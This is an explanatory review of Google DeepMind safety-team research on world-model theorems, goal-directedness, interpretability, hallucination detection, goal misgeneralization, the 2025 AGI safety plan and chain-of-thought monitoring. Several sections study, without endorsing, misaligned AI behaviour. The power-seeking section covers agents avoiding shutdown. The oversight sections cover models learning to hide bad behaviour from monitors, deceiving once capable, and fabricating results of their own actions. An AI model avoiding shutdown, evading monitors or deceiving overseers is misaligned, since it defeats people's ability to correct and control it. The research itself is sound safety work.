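Formal definitions of deception, harm and intent often require a causal model of an AI's surroundings, and such models are hard to build. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that a sufficiently adaptable agent must already have learned such a model.

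They measure performance by regret, the gap between the agent's expected utility and the best achievable. They call an agent robust if its regret stays at or below some small number δ under a very wide range of changes to its environment. These changes include fixing any variable at a chosen value, shifting it, and randomly mixing such changes. The agent knows what has changed but can't retrain.

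The theorem shows that such an agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct which variables cause which, and with what probabilities, among all the variables that affect its utility. The reconstruction is exact when δ = 0. For small δ, the errors grow in proportion to δ, and the reconstruction may miss weak causal links.

The proof looks for the points at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose a doctor scores a point for correctly guessing whether a patient has a disease that 20% of patients have. In a series of scenarios, a researcher gives the patient the disease with probability r and otherwise changes nothing, so the chance of disease is r + (1 − r) × 0.2. An ideal doctor switches from guessing "no" to guessing "yes" when this passes 50%, at r = 0.375. Someone who sees only the switch can recover the original rate:

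(0.5 − 0.375) / (1 − 0.375) = 0.2.

Enough switching points of this kind reveal the whole causal model.

The theorem covers single decisions that don't affect the environment. It applies to a diagnosis, for example, but not a treatment. Richens and Everitt expect it to hold more widely, since this restriction mainly simplifies the proof. The theorem also assumes that the best decision depends on the environment's probabilities and that the observer knows the agent's utility function. Even under these assumptions there are exceptions, but only in environments with very finely balanced parameters.

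### From new environments to new goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proved a related result for agents that act over many steps. Here the environment stays the same and the goals vary. A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

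| | Robust agents (2024) | General agents (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | The environment | The goal |
| Effect of actions | None on the environment | They move it from state to state |
| What the agent sees | Possibly only some variables | Everything |
| What it must have learned | Causal links and their probabilities | The chance that an action in one state leads to another |

An observer can extract these chances by offering the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and seeing which one it pursues, since that shows which is more achievable. If the true probability of a transition is P, the error is at most

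√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

With δ = 0.1 and P = 0.5, an agent that can handle 51 subgoals must have learned P to within about 0.11. For an agent that can handle 201, the margin shrinks to about 0.05. For a rare event with P = 0.01, the 51-subgoal agent's error could be 0.02, twice the probability itself. The theorem therefore guarantees little about an agent's knowledge of rare events, which often matter most for safety.

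It also doesn't cover agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent can be optimal without its choices revealing anything about these probabilities.

Adapting to new environments takes more knowledge than adapting to new goals. If two things always change together, an agent can plan well without knowing which causes the other, but it needs to know once someone intervenes on one of them.

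A small experiment tested the 2025 method on an agent that broke the theorem's conditions, because it failed completely at some goals of every length. The environment had 20 states and 5 actions. The extracted model was still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agent learned to handle longer goals.

### Whether the tools apply to powerful agents

In the 2024 post, Shah and colleagues write that the robust-agents theorem suggests "some causal tools are likely to apply to any sufficiently powerful agent". The theorem gives this some support. If an agent copes with almost any change to its surroundings, it has a causal model, so definitions of deception or harm that require such a model could apply to it.

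But a powerful model isn't necessarily robust. It could be good enough at hacking to be dangerous and still cope badly with many other changes. Richens and Everitt expect agents that are robust to fewer changes to have learned some causal knowledge, though less of it, and they haven't proved how much. The 2024 theorem also excludes agents that act on their environment, as AI agents do. The 2025 theorem requires that agents see all of their environment, which AI agents rarely do. The inference is a reasonable guess about very general future systems, but it doesn't follow for every powerful system.

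Both theorems also concern information that someone could in principle recover from an agent's choices. Neither shows that the agent uses this information to plan, or that extracting it from a large model would be practical.

The post also expresses the hope that algorithms for discovering agents could "in principle" determine what those agents are optimizing for. The world-model theorems can't do this because they take the goal as given. Richens and colleagues describe environment, goal and policy as a triangle in which any two can help determine the third. Their method recovers the environment from the policy and the goal. To find a deployed model's goal, researchers would have to start from its policy and the environment, and they would need to observe it in several environments to identify the goal fully.

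Watching a model in one environment may not even be enough to predict its next choice. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, imagine a medical AI that has learned exactly how well two treatments work. Treatment A succeeds in 40% of patients and B in 60%. The AI then meets patients who take another drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two causal models fit everything it has seen so far, but they disagree about these patients:

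| Causal model | Treatment A succeeds | Treatment B succeeds | Treatment the AI would choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 80% | B |
| Second | 80% | 40% | A |

An observer can't tell which model the AI has learned, even knowing that the AI chooses actions for the best average outcome. In other cases, past behavior rules out some choices, and Bellot and colleagues give an exact condition for when it does. In the 2024 theorem, the observer can identify the model only because they see the agent respond to a huge range of changes.

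In their 2026 update, Shah and Farquhar write that the general-agents result lets researchers identify an agent's "implicit beliefs" from its behavior. The main theorem, however, recovers the real environment's probabilities. A variant recovers the agent's own model, but only by assuming that the agent has one and nearly always acts well by that model's standards.

### Measuring goal-directedness

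Detecting goal-directedness was already on the team's 2023 list, and its later work turned the yes-or-no test for agents into a matter of degree. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better they can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a certain goal, with whatever level of skill fits best, than by guessing at random. If a mouse can see whether the cheese is on the left or right and moves toward it 80% of the time, its score is

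0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ 0.19.

A mouse that always moves toward the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. Easy goals give lower scores because many policies reach them by accident.

The measure is hard to apply to language models. Any system with predictable outputs gets the maximum score for the "goal" of producing exactly those outputs, so researchers have to choose some effect on the world to measure instead. If they overlook the effect the system is pursuing, its score may be misleadingly low.

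Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, took a different approach. They wanted to separate a model's effort from its ability, so they compared its performance with what it could have achieved by making full use of its abilities:

goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (full use of abilities − random).

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but every measurement was noisy. The researchers separately tested how accurately it could measure a single block, and used the result to simulate the best tower it could build. If random towers average 15 cm, simulated ones 17 cm and actual ones 16.5 cm, the score is (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.75.

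Most of the eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic scored below 1 on at least some tasks. All of them measured blocks less often when measuring was only one step in a larger job. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and started building anyway. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little. The models ranked similarly across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something stable about each model. But the scores are weak evidence about current agents, because all the tasks involved stacking blocks and the researchers left out reasoning models, which often made up the results of their own actions.

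The test also covers only the goal in the prompt, not one that a model may have learned through goal misgeneralization. A model might score low because it is pursuing another goal, such as keeping its answers short, or because it is pursuing the prompted goal only weakly.

Looking inside the model might help tell these cases apart. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combined behavioral tests with probes for information about the goal in an agent's activations. The agent still pursued its goal when researchers changed its surroundings without making the task harder, but irrelevant cues that looked like goals affected its behavior. The team's own plans still center on behavior. In July 2026, Shah and Farquhar hoped to develop this work into a general theory of "behavioural interpretability" and practical tools for AI agents.

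## Single-question studies and what they settled

Alongside its long-running programs, the team ran studies that each tried to answer one question. Some looked inside networks before the team turned to sparse autoencoders, and others tested whether an idea deserved more investment. Shah and colleagues briefly assess each study, several of them negatively.

### Finding the parts that matter in a large model

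A circuit is a set of parts of a network that together produce a certain behavior. By 2023 researchers had worked out several circuits, but mostly in small models. A well-known one handles a point of English grammar in a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tried the same methods on Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters.

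They studied multiple-choice questions with answers labeled A to D, which smaller versions of Chinchilla couldn't handle.

| Parameters | Accuracy when choosing a letter | Accuracy when scored on the answer's text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

Guessing would score 25%, so the middle model had some information about the right answers but couldn't match them to letters. The study covers only this matching step, not how Chinchilla finds the answer.

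Each of Chinchilla's 80 layers has 64 attention heads, which move information between places in the text, and one MLP, which processes the information at each place. These parts add their outputs to a running total that determines the final scores for A, B, C and D, so the researchers could calculate how much each part directly contributed to the correct letter's score. Of the 5,200 parts, 45 supplied 80% of the positive contributions.

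To check this, the researchers used activation patching. They ran Chinchilla on two questions with different correct letters and copied the outputs of the 45 parts from one run into the other. Chinchilla then mostly gave the correct letter for the question the outputs came from.

The most interesting parts were attention heads that copy the correct label to the end of the prompt. A head does this by comparing a query, a list of numbers computed at the end of the prompt, with a key at each earlier position. The researchers reduced these queries and keys to three dimensions without hurting the heads' performance. The keys for A, B, C and D formed a tetrahedron, the only arrangement of four points in three dimensions in which all are equally far apart.

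The researchers guessed that the three dimensions encode an item's place in a list, such as "second item" for B. If so, the simplified heads should also work with other labels. With random letters such as O, E, B and P, the simplified heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the numbers 1 to 4, Chinchilla did the task badly and the heads seemed to contribute nothing. The two parts with the largest direct contributions also mattered much less when patched, and the researchers had no satisfying explanation for this.

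Shah and colleagues conclude that the techniques scaled and that the team "gained significant understanding" of how Chinchilla picks the answer letter. The study supports this conclusion for finding the relevant parts of the model, but much less for explaining what information those parts use. Lieberum and colleagues, who wrote the study, called the results "relatively noisy and at times contradictory".

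### A shortcut for patching

Patching each part of a model separately takes one run per part. Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 word fragments, counting each neuron once per fragment, so patching them all at ten runs a second would take more than eight years. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) studied attribution patching, a shortcut that estimates the effect of every activation from two forward passes and one backward pass. A forward pass is an ordinary run of the model, and a backward pass calculates how a tiny change in each activation would affect the result.

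In one of their examples, a prompt gives the city Barcelona and the model should supply the country, Spain. A second prompt about Beijing provides the replacement activations. If n is a neuron's activation and L is the model's loss on the answer "Spain", the true effect of patching that neuron is

I(n) = L(Barcelona run with n set to n_Beijing) − L(ordinary Barcelona run).

Attribution patching replaces this with a straight-line estimate:

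Î(n) = (n_Beijing − n_Barcelona) × ∂L/∂n.

The two forward passes give the two values of n, and the backward pass gives the slope ∂L/∂n for the Barcelona run. If the activation would rise from 2.0 to 2.5 and the slope is 0.4, the estimated effect is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

The estimate can miss important parts in two ways. One is saturation, which affects the queries and keys of attention heads. A head turns its comparison scores into weights between 0 and 1, and near either end the weight hardly responds to small changes in the score. For example, a score of 6 might give a weight of 0.998, and patching might lower the score to −2 and the weight to 0.12. The slope at 6 is only about 0.0025, so the straight-line estimate is a drop of 0.02 when the true drop is 0.88. The team fixes this by recalculating the attention weights exactly and using the straight-line estimate only for the rest of the model.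 For all heads together, this takes less compute than two more forward passes.

The other problem is that a part's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers may nearly cancel. If the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, the total is 0.10. A 10% error that makes the indirect effect −0.99 would shrink the estimated total to 0.01. The team therefore repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking that layer's influence each time, and averages the sizes of the resulting estimates. Blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect reveals the direct effect. An 80-layer model needs 80 extra backward passes, which is still very few compared with 2.7 billion runs.

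AtP* is attribution patching with both fixes. On Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, attribution patching found the most important parts with less compute than any alternative the team tried, and AtP* missed fewer of them. Users can remove false alarms by actually patching the top candidates. They can also patch random groups of the remaining parts to put a statistical limit on the size of any missed effect.

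Kramár and colleagues tested whether AtP* ranks a model's parts in the right order. They used only a few sets of prompts and present no evidence on whether the method gets the size of each effect right, so the experiments support a narrower claim than Shah and colleagues' description of AtP* as "an impressively good approximation to full activation patching". A good ranking is enough for someone who wants a shortlist of parts to check, which is how the team recommends using the method.

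### Memorized facts and compiled models

In *Fact Finding*, a December 2023 project, the team tried to explain how a model looks up a fact. It prompted Pythia 2.8B with text such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", covering 1,500 athletes in baseball, basketball and American football. The team chose facts because it expected the model to compress a great many of them into its neurons by superposition.

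The team found that, roughly, the first two attention layers combine the first name and surname, and the next few MLP layers turn the combined name into a representation from which a linear probe can read the sport. Attention heads in later layers then carry the sport to the output.

The team could not explain how the MLP layers do the lookup. One hypothesis was that the early layers give each name an arbitrary code, unrelated to the sport, and the later layers look up that code. If so, a probe for the sport should have done no better than chance in the early layers, but its accuracy improved steadily from layer to layer. That ruled out the strict version of the hypothesis, but the team couldn't settle whether a looser version was true.

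The team gave up after six or seven person-months, suspecting that there was little to find because memorized facts have no common rule. Knowing that Tim Duncan played basketball does not help predict that George Brett played baseball, so there is no reason for a network to store such facts in an orderly way. The experiment also covered only 1,500 facts, spread over layers with about 50,000 neurons.

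Shah and colleagues say the work "didn't reach its ambitious goal". They say it did provide further evidence of superposition, refute some simple hypotheses, and lead to the advice to treat the early layers as a "multi-token embedding", a table that gives a whole name its meaning. The team also took the failure as evidence against the goal of fully reverse-engineering a model, which its interpretability researchers formally gave up two years later.

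Interpretability tools are also hard to test because nobody knows the correct explanation of how a trained model works. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a program that turns human-readable code directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind language models. A researcher could write a short program, compile it, and check whether an interpretability tool recovers it.

People used Tracr less than the team had hoped because, as Shah and colleagues explain, compiled models are very different from trained ones. The team had known about this risk, and *Tracr* had listed realism among the tool's limitations. An interpretability tool that fails on a compiled model is probably no good, but one that works there may still fail on a trained model with features in superposition. One later use is *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024), which concerns getting from the weights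 back to the code.

### Reading a model's beliefs without labels

If researchers could read what a model believes, they could compare it with what the model says and catch it lying. The obvious method is to train a probe on statements labeled true or false, but people can label only what they know, so the probe might learn what humans believe instead. This would matter most for a superhuman model.

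*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which needs no labels. For each question, it creates one text that ends in "Yes" and another that ends in "No". A probe reads the model's activations on each and gives probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that the answer is true. Training minimizes

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term of the loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second penalizes probabilities near 0.5, so 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. Some researchers hoped that only a few features in a model would behave like this, so that they could list them all and pick out the model's own beliefs.

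Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss used in contrast-consistent search (CCS) doesn't single out beliefs. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions a cat, a probe has a loss of exactly zero if it assigns probability 1 to the answer "yes" (p⁺) and 0 to "no" (p⁻) when the question has the property, and the reverse when it doesn't. The proof doesn't show that training would find such a probe, or that a simple probe could represent the property, so the team tested this with experiments.

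- **Random words.** The team had Chinchilla classify movie reviews as positive or negative, and added "Banana" or "Shed" to each prompt at random. CCS and two simpler label-free methods then did no better than chance on the reviews. The simpler methods mostly detected the added word instead, and so did CCS from many of its random starting points.
- **A stated opinion.** When the prompt included what a character called Alice thought of the review, the methods predicted Alice's opinion.
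- **An implied opinion.** In another task, Alice answered correctly except about companies, because she disliked capitalism. On new questions about companies, almost half of the CCS probes predicted her wrong answer. The simpler methods mostly didn't.
- **An ordinary change of wording.** On questions that invite common misconceptions, telling the model to interpret each question literally made the methods more accurate. Nothing in the methods' theory indicates which wording to use.

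The methods find whatever is most prominent in the activations, which is sometimes the truth, so a user who doesn't know what else is prominent in the data can't tell whether the method has worked. In a poll among themselves, the researchers gave a probability of more than 95% that CCS would not directly help align models, and about 70% that consistency-based methods in general would not.

Shah and colleagues write that the team aimed to find many truth-like features, especially ones that represent the beliefs of other people or agents, and "didn't quite hit that goal". The experiments found features that CCS wrongly identifies as truth, but these need not be beliefs. The probe that seems to track Alice's opinion might only detect whether her word, "positive" or "negative", matches the one at the end of the prompt. The team also looked for the beliefs of people with particular political views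 and found only inconsistent, inaccurate probes.

The post says this was likely because the model wasn't strong enough. When the study came out, the researchers also considered that there might be a bug, that the model might have generalized poorly from their training examples, or that the idea itself might be wrong. Most of them still gave the idea a 90 to 95% chance of being right.

Later work has treated prominent distractions as a central problem for these methods. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) starts from the observation that CCS removes the most prominent difference between the "Yes" and "No" texts, but the next most prominent one may not be knowledge either. Anthropic has since run tests with prominent features other than truth, and expects most label-free techniques to struggle with them.

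### Why grokking happens

In grokking, a network masters its training examples long before it can handle new ones. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) attributes this delay to competition between two circuits, one that memorizes the examples and one that has learned the general rule. The memorizing circuit develops faster, but the general one is more efficient, meaning it gives equally confident answers with smaller weights. Training usually includes weight decay, which steadily pushes weights toward zero, so the network gradually shifts to the general circuit.

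Memorizing takes more capacity with every added example, while the rule costs the same however many there are. As a simplified illustration, suppose memorizing costs one unit per example and the rule costs 1,000 units. The rule is then cheaper only if there are more than 1,000 examples. This led the researchers to four predictions, all of which they confirmed in one-layer networks:

1. The memorizing circuit becomes less efficient as the number of examples grows, and the general one doesn't.
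2. A network that has already learned the rule will lose it if training continues on too few examples. The researchers called this ungrokking and predicted that it would set in abruptly around a critical number of examples.
3. The strength of weight decay doesn't affect how well the network does on new examples after ungrokking, since it doesn't change which circuit is more efficient.
4. Near the critical number, where the circuits are about equally efficient, a network may improve late but only partially.

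Ungrokking is the most impressive of these. People don't normally expect more training on examples of the same task to make a network lose a general skill. The theory predicted both the loss and roughly where it would start.

Shah and colleagues call the explanation compelling, and the evidence supports that judgment for networks of this kind. The team stopped this research because it had not produced safety benefits, though it thought the insights might still help people detect new capabilities. The benefits probably didn't appear because a language model learns a huge number of skills at once from data nobody has sorted by skill, so researchers can't use a simple count of examples to predict when a dangerous skill will emerge.

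### The argument that trained agents would seek power

An agent can make more progress toward almost any goal if it has money and can't be switched off. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) made this idea precise by defining power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. It proved that in many environments where an agent can be shut down, the best strategy for most reward functions is to avoid shutdown. But real agents don't follow the best strategy. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extended the result to many other ways of making decisions, as long as changing the agent's target can change what it does.

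These results concern most possible goals, but developers train a model toward a particular one. The team's short paper *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) applies the argument to the goals consistent with an agent's training. Goal misgeneralization arises because many goals would have earned the same rewards in training but lead to different behavior in a new situation.

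Suppose that in the new situation the agent chooses between shutdown and a state it can return to forever, neither of which occurred in training. The agent values each future step at 99% of the one before, so a reward of 1 at every step is worth 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100 in total. It can collect the reward for shutdown only once.

| Goal | Reward for shutdown | Reward per step in the other state | Total value of the other state | Choice |
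|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 0.01 | 1 | Shutdown |
| First, with the two rewards swapped | 0.01 | 5 | 500 | Avoid shutdown |
| Second | 2 | 1 | 100 | Avoid shutdown |
| Second, with the two rewards swapped | 1 | 2 | 200 | Avoid shutdown |

Swapping the rewards doesn't change anything the agent experienced in training, so if a goal is consistent with training, its swapped version is too. A swap turns every goal that favors shutdown into one that avoids it, but many goals avoid shutdown both before and after a swap. So more of the goals consistent with training avoid shutdown than favor it.

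Shah and colleagues note that the argument still assumes the system is pursuing a goal. It also requires an assumption about which goal training selects. Counting goals shows what is likely only if training does not strongly favor goals that lead the system to accept shutdown, and developers will try to make training favor them. For example, they could include shutdown in the training tasks, in which case the swap would change the training rewards.

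*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) raises a further limitation. In many situations, none of an agent's options clearly gives it more power than the others, so a general tendency to seek power doesn't predict what it will do. The tendency is more predictive when an agent could gain absolute or nearly absolute power. People worry about that case most, so the argument remains relevant, but it is of little use for predicting the everyday behavior of current agents.

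### Detecting false answers by asking again

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) studied confabulations, which are wrong answers that vary arbitrarily when someone repeats the question. For example, a model asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets might correctly name the protein variant KRAS G12C one time and wrongly name G12D another.

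Simply counting different answers doesn't work, because a model can express the same answer in many ways. The researchers therefore sample several answers and group them by meaning, using a language model to check whether each of two answers implies the other. They then calculate the entropy of the groups:

SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c),

where P(c) is the probability that an answer belongs to group c. A simple version estimates P(c) as the share of sampled answers in the group. Suppose a model answers two questions ten times each.

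| Question | Ten answers | Entropy of wordings | Entropy of meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of France? | "Paris" 5 times, "It's Paris" 3 times, "France's capital is Paris" twice | 1.03 | 0 |
| What does sotorasib target? | "KRAS G12C" 6 times, "KRAS G12D" 4 times | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Judged by wording, the model seems less sure about Paris than about the drug. Grouping the answers by meaning corrects this.

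Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy predicted which answers were wrong with an average AUROC of 0.790 (guessing scores 0.5). Entropy without grouping scored 0.691, and asking the model whether its own answer was true scored 0.698. A classifier trained on the model's activations scored 0.687 and got worse on questions unlike its training examples. Semantic entropy avoids this problem because it needs no training. For longer texts, the researchers had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people, split them into 150 claims and turned each claim into questions to put back to the model. Semantic entropy mostly outperformed the alternatives on these claims as well.

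The method can group answers incorrectly. In one example, it treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers. It also multiplies the computation needed, since it used ten answers for each question. The Decoder's *Researchers develop low-cost method to detect AI hallucinations* describes a follow-up from Oxford that needs less computation. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* suggests using semantic entropy as a safety check in medicine, which is sensible as long as nobody takes a low score as proof that an answer is right.

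If a model repeats the same misconception or lie every time, its semantic entropy is zero. Farquhar stated this limitation in the University of Oxford's announcement (2024) and said that the most dangerous failures are confident and systematic. The method therefore helps with an important everyday problem but does little against deliberate deception. All four researchers gave Oxford as their affiliation on the paper, so the post rightly lists it as a collaboration.

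### How far to trust the verdicts

The post is most critical of *Fact Finding*, Tracr, the search for truth-like features and the work on grokking. By August 2024 the team had little at stake in any of the four, so criticizing them was fairly easy. Shah and colleagues don't express similar doubts about sparse autoencoders, in which the team was still investing heavily, although the team had openly done so when it released Gemma Scope. Debate is an important exception, because the team reported disappointing results for it while it was still one of the main bets.

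The post's praise needs more checking than its criticism, since Shah and colleagues describe the Chinchilla and AtP* results less cautiously than the papers do. They also tend to judge a study by whether it answered its research question. They report that semantic entropy appeared in roughly 500 newspapers and magazines, but grokking is the only one of these topics for which they say whether the research delivered the safety benefits the team had hoped for.

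## The gap the team admitted and what it did about it

Shah and colleagues ended the 2024 post by acknowledging that their three bets "do not necessarily add up to a systematic way of addressing risk". The team was therefore revising its whole approach, and called this revision perhaps its most important current project. They also noted that amplified oversight could work perfectly and still not produce an aligned model.

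### Why perfect oversight might not be enough

The post makes this argument in a few lines. Spelled out, it has four premises:

1. With perfect amplified oversight, a model gets correct feedback on what it does in training.
2. After training, it will meet situations unlike those it met in training.
3. Different goals can earn the same feedback in training but lead to different behavior in new situations.
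4. Training may settle on a goal that the developers didn't intend.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a case that fits all four. In a simulated 3D world, an agent had to visit colored spheres in an order that changed from game to game. It gained points for visiting the right sphere and lost them for visiting a wrong one. During training, a bot that knew the order was often present, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then swapped in a bot that always went in a wrong order. The agent followed that one too and did far worse than if it had moved at random, even though it could see that it was losing points. It still got around obstacles skillfully, so its abilities had carried over to the new situation.

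The feedback in this case was correct, since following the bot never earned points in itself. But the agent had a side task of predicting the bot's position, which may have drawn its attention to the bot.

Deployed models will almost certainly encounter new situations. If an overseer kept judging the model after release, perfect judgments would expose any bad behavior. But amplified oversight may cost too much to run on every output, and a judgment made after an irreversible action comes too late to prevent it.

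Language models can also pick up a rule that fits their examples but isn't the intended one. The researchers gave Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, ten sample dialogues about simple sums in which it had to ask the user for the values of two unknowns. When they gave it 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it still asked, "What's 6?"

Nobody knows how often training settles on an unintended goal. The researchers built many of their examples to show the problem, so the examples provide little evidence of how common it is. Real cases can also be ambiguous. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on shoplifting. It may have generalized badly from harmless questions, but OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded such answers. The evidence therefore supports the post's cautious claim that perfect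 oversight is "not clearly sufficient", but doesn't show that such oversight would probably fail.

### The remedies named in 2024

The post lists adversarial training, uncertainty estimation and monitoring, without going into detail.

In adversarial training, developers search for situations in which the model behaves badly and add them to its training. *Goal Misgeneralization* illustrates the value of varied training with a small game in which agents collected apples and could pick up shields against monsters. Agents trained on games of 25 steps, in which monsters were nearly always around, kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. Agents trained on games of 100 steps had seen what happens without monsters and didn't make this mistake. The fix was easy because the researchers knew what was missing, but developers of a general-purpose model would have to anticipate every feature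 of the world that happened to stay constant during training.

Uncertainty estimation could help with situations that nobody anticipated. Developers might train several models that all fit the training data and ask a person whenever the models disagree. One version of the sphere agent might have learned to follow the bot and another to seek points, so the two would disagree when the bot was bad. The drawback is that the person would have to answer too many questions. If each of 20 models independently dissents for no good reason 1% of the time, they will disagree in 1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18% of cases. The method also fails if all the models have learned the same wrong goal.

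Monitoring means checking what a model does in use. It doesn't correct the model's goal, but it may catch harmful actions in time.

### The April 2025 plan

The promised revision, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, appeared less than eight months after the post. It has separate plans for misuse and misalignment, which together include all three bets and all three remedies.

| Work named in 2024 | Role in the 2025 plan |
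|---|---|
| Dangerous capability evaluations | Show whether a model needs protections against misuse, and whether it could do severe harm if it were misaligned |
| Amplified oversight | Provides the feedback for training an aligned model, and can check the most suspicious outputs in use |
| Adversarial training | Part of "robust training", which widens the range of situations in training |
| Uncertainty estimation | Helps developers choose new training situations, and helps a monitor decide when to ask for a closer look |
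| Monitoring | Limits the damage from misuse or from a misaligned model |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Could strengthen the other methods, but wasn't ready to in 2025 |

To prevent misuse, developers try to keep dangerous abilities away from people who would abuse them. They protect the model's weights from theft, train the model to refuse harmful requests, watch for abuse and, if necessary, restrict access to vetted users. A red team then tries to get past these protections. The team gets advantages, such as full knowledge of how the protections work, to make up for the much greater effort that real attackers may put in.

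The plan for misalignment has two lines of defense. Developers first try to train an aligned model. In case that fails, they also limit the model's access and monitor it constantly, as they would an employee who might be a saboteur. A monitor that uses little compute reads everything and passes suspicious cases to one that uses more. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) adds that a monitor must detect when its judgment is uncertain, and should then reject the action or flag it for review.

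The plan also describes four ways to argue that a model is safe:

- **Inability.** It is too weak to cause severe harm.
- **Supervision.** People or other AI systems would notice a harmful action and stop it.
- **Incentives.** Its training gave it the intended goal.
- **Understanding.** Researchers know its workings well enough to certify its outputs.

Amplified oversight mainly supports the argument from incentives, which still has the gap the team admitted in 2024. The team writes that goal misgeneralization is a significant challenge to this argument, because it is unclear how to show that training covered enough of the situations a model may face. The plan explains the source of the problem, and what else might limit the harm, more clearly than the 2024 post did, but it doesn't solve the problem. The team calls the plan a research agenda and says many problems remain open.

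### Objections to the plan

One long review praised Google for publishing its plan but argued that the plan was mostly about detecting misalignment. As the reviewer described it, once developers can tell good outputs from bad ones, they train the model in the usual way and hope the good behavior carries over. The reviewer also doubted that monitoring would help much if training had failed, since a model that had fooled its judge in training would probably fool the same judge later.

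The team partly anticipated the point about judges. It suggests that developers may want to avoid training the model on the monitor's verdicts, because the model could learn to hide bad behavior from the monitor. That would help, though a monitor might still share the training judge's blind spots. The objection about behavior carrying over is harder to answer, because the team doesn't know how to show that training has covered enough.

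The reviewer's other main objection was to an assumption the team calls approximate continuity. Under this assumption, AI abilities shouldn't make large, sudden jumps if computing power and research effort increase gradually, so researchers can test their methods on each generation before the next. The reviewer thought this was unsafe to assume and cited GPT-3 and GPT-4 as fairly sudden jumps. A team member replied that the assumption allows for larger jumps than those, that continuous progress can still be very fast, and that the team could be wrong.

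This reply makes the assumption easier to accept, but it covers only abilities, and Shah thinks a model's inclinations are less predictable. For instance, a model might start deceiving people only once it is capable enough to get away with it.

On the Alignment Forum, a reader objected to using each generation of AI to judge the training of the next, expecting each new model to be no better aligned than its predecessor, and probably worse. A team member thought alignment could either improve or worsen. It could improve because a more capable model is better at finding situations in which it would misbehave, so its successor can train on a wider range of them. This could help with the gap the team had admitted, but only if the older model searches honestly for its own faults.

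Another reader liked the plan but thought safety at Google DeepMind depended more on whether the company's leaders would accept moderately costly measures. A research plan can't settle that, and Shah's team only advises on launches.

### Reasoning that people can read

The 2024 post doesn't mention chain of thought, a model's written reasoning. By July 2026, Shah and Farquhar were listing work on it first among the team's highlights. They recall that many researchers used to dismiss chain of thought because it often leaves out the real reasons for an answer. The team thought these omissions happened mostly on easy tasks, where the model doesn't need to write anything down.

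The design of current models gives a reason to expect more on hard tasks. For each word fragment a model writes, information passes up through a fixed number of layers and can't go back down. A result from a late layer can reach an early layer only if the model writes something down and reads it again, so a long enough series of steps, each depending on the last, has to pass through the text. This argument is central to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by about 40 researchers, including Shah as well as researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic.

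The argument doesn't guarantee that people can understand the text. Models mostly use words in their ordinary senses because they learned from human writing, but heavy training that rewards only correct answers could make them do this less. Korbak and colleagues also warn that a model's written reasoning could look harmless while the incriminating part stays inside the model's layers.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turned the argument into a number. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of simple operations, such as additions, that a model can carry out between points where people can read its reasoning. For the largest Gemma 3 model, the depth is at most

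11,322 + 20 log₂ T,

where T is the length of the text in word fragments. At the maximum length of 131,072 fragments, log₂ T is 17 and the limit is 11,662. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps. If the model reasoned in unreadable vectors instead of words, each new vector could add another pass through all the layers, so the depth would grow in proportion to the length of the reasoning.

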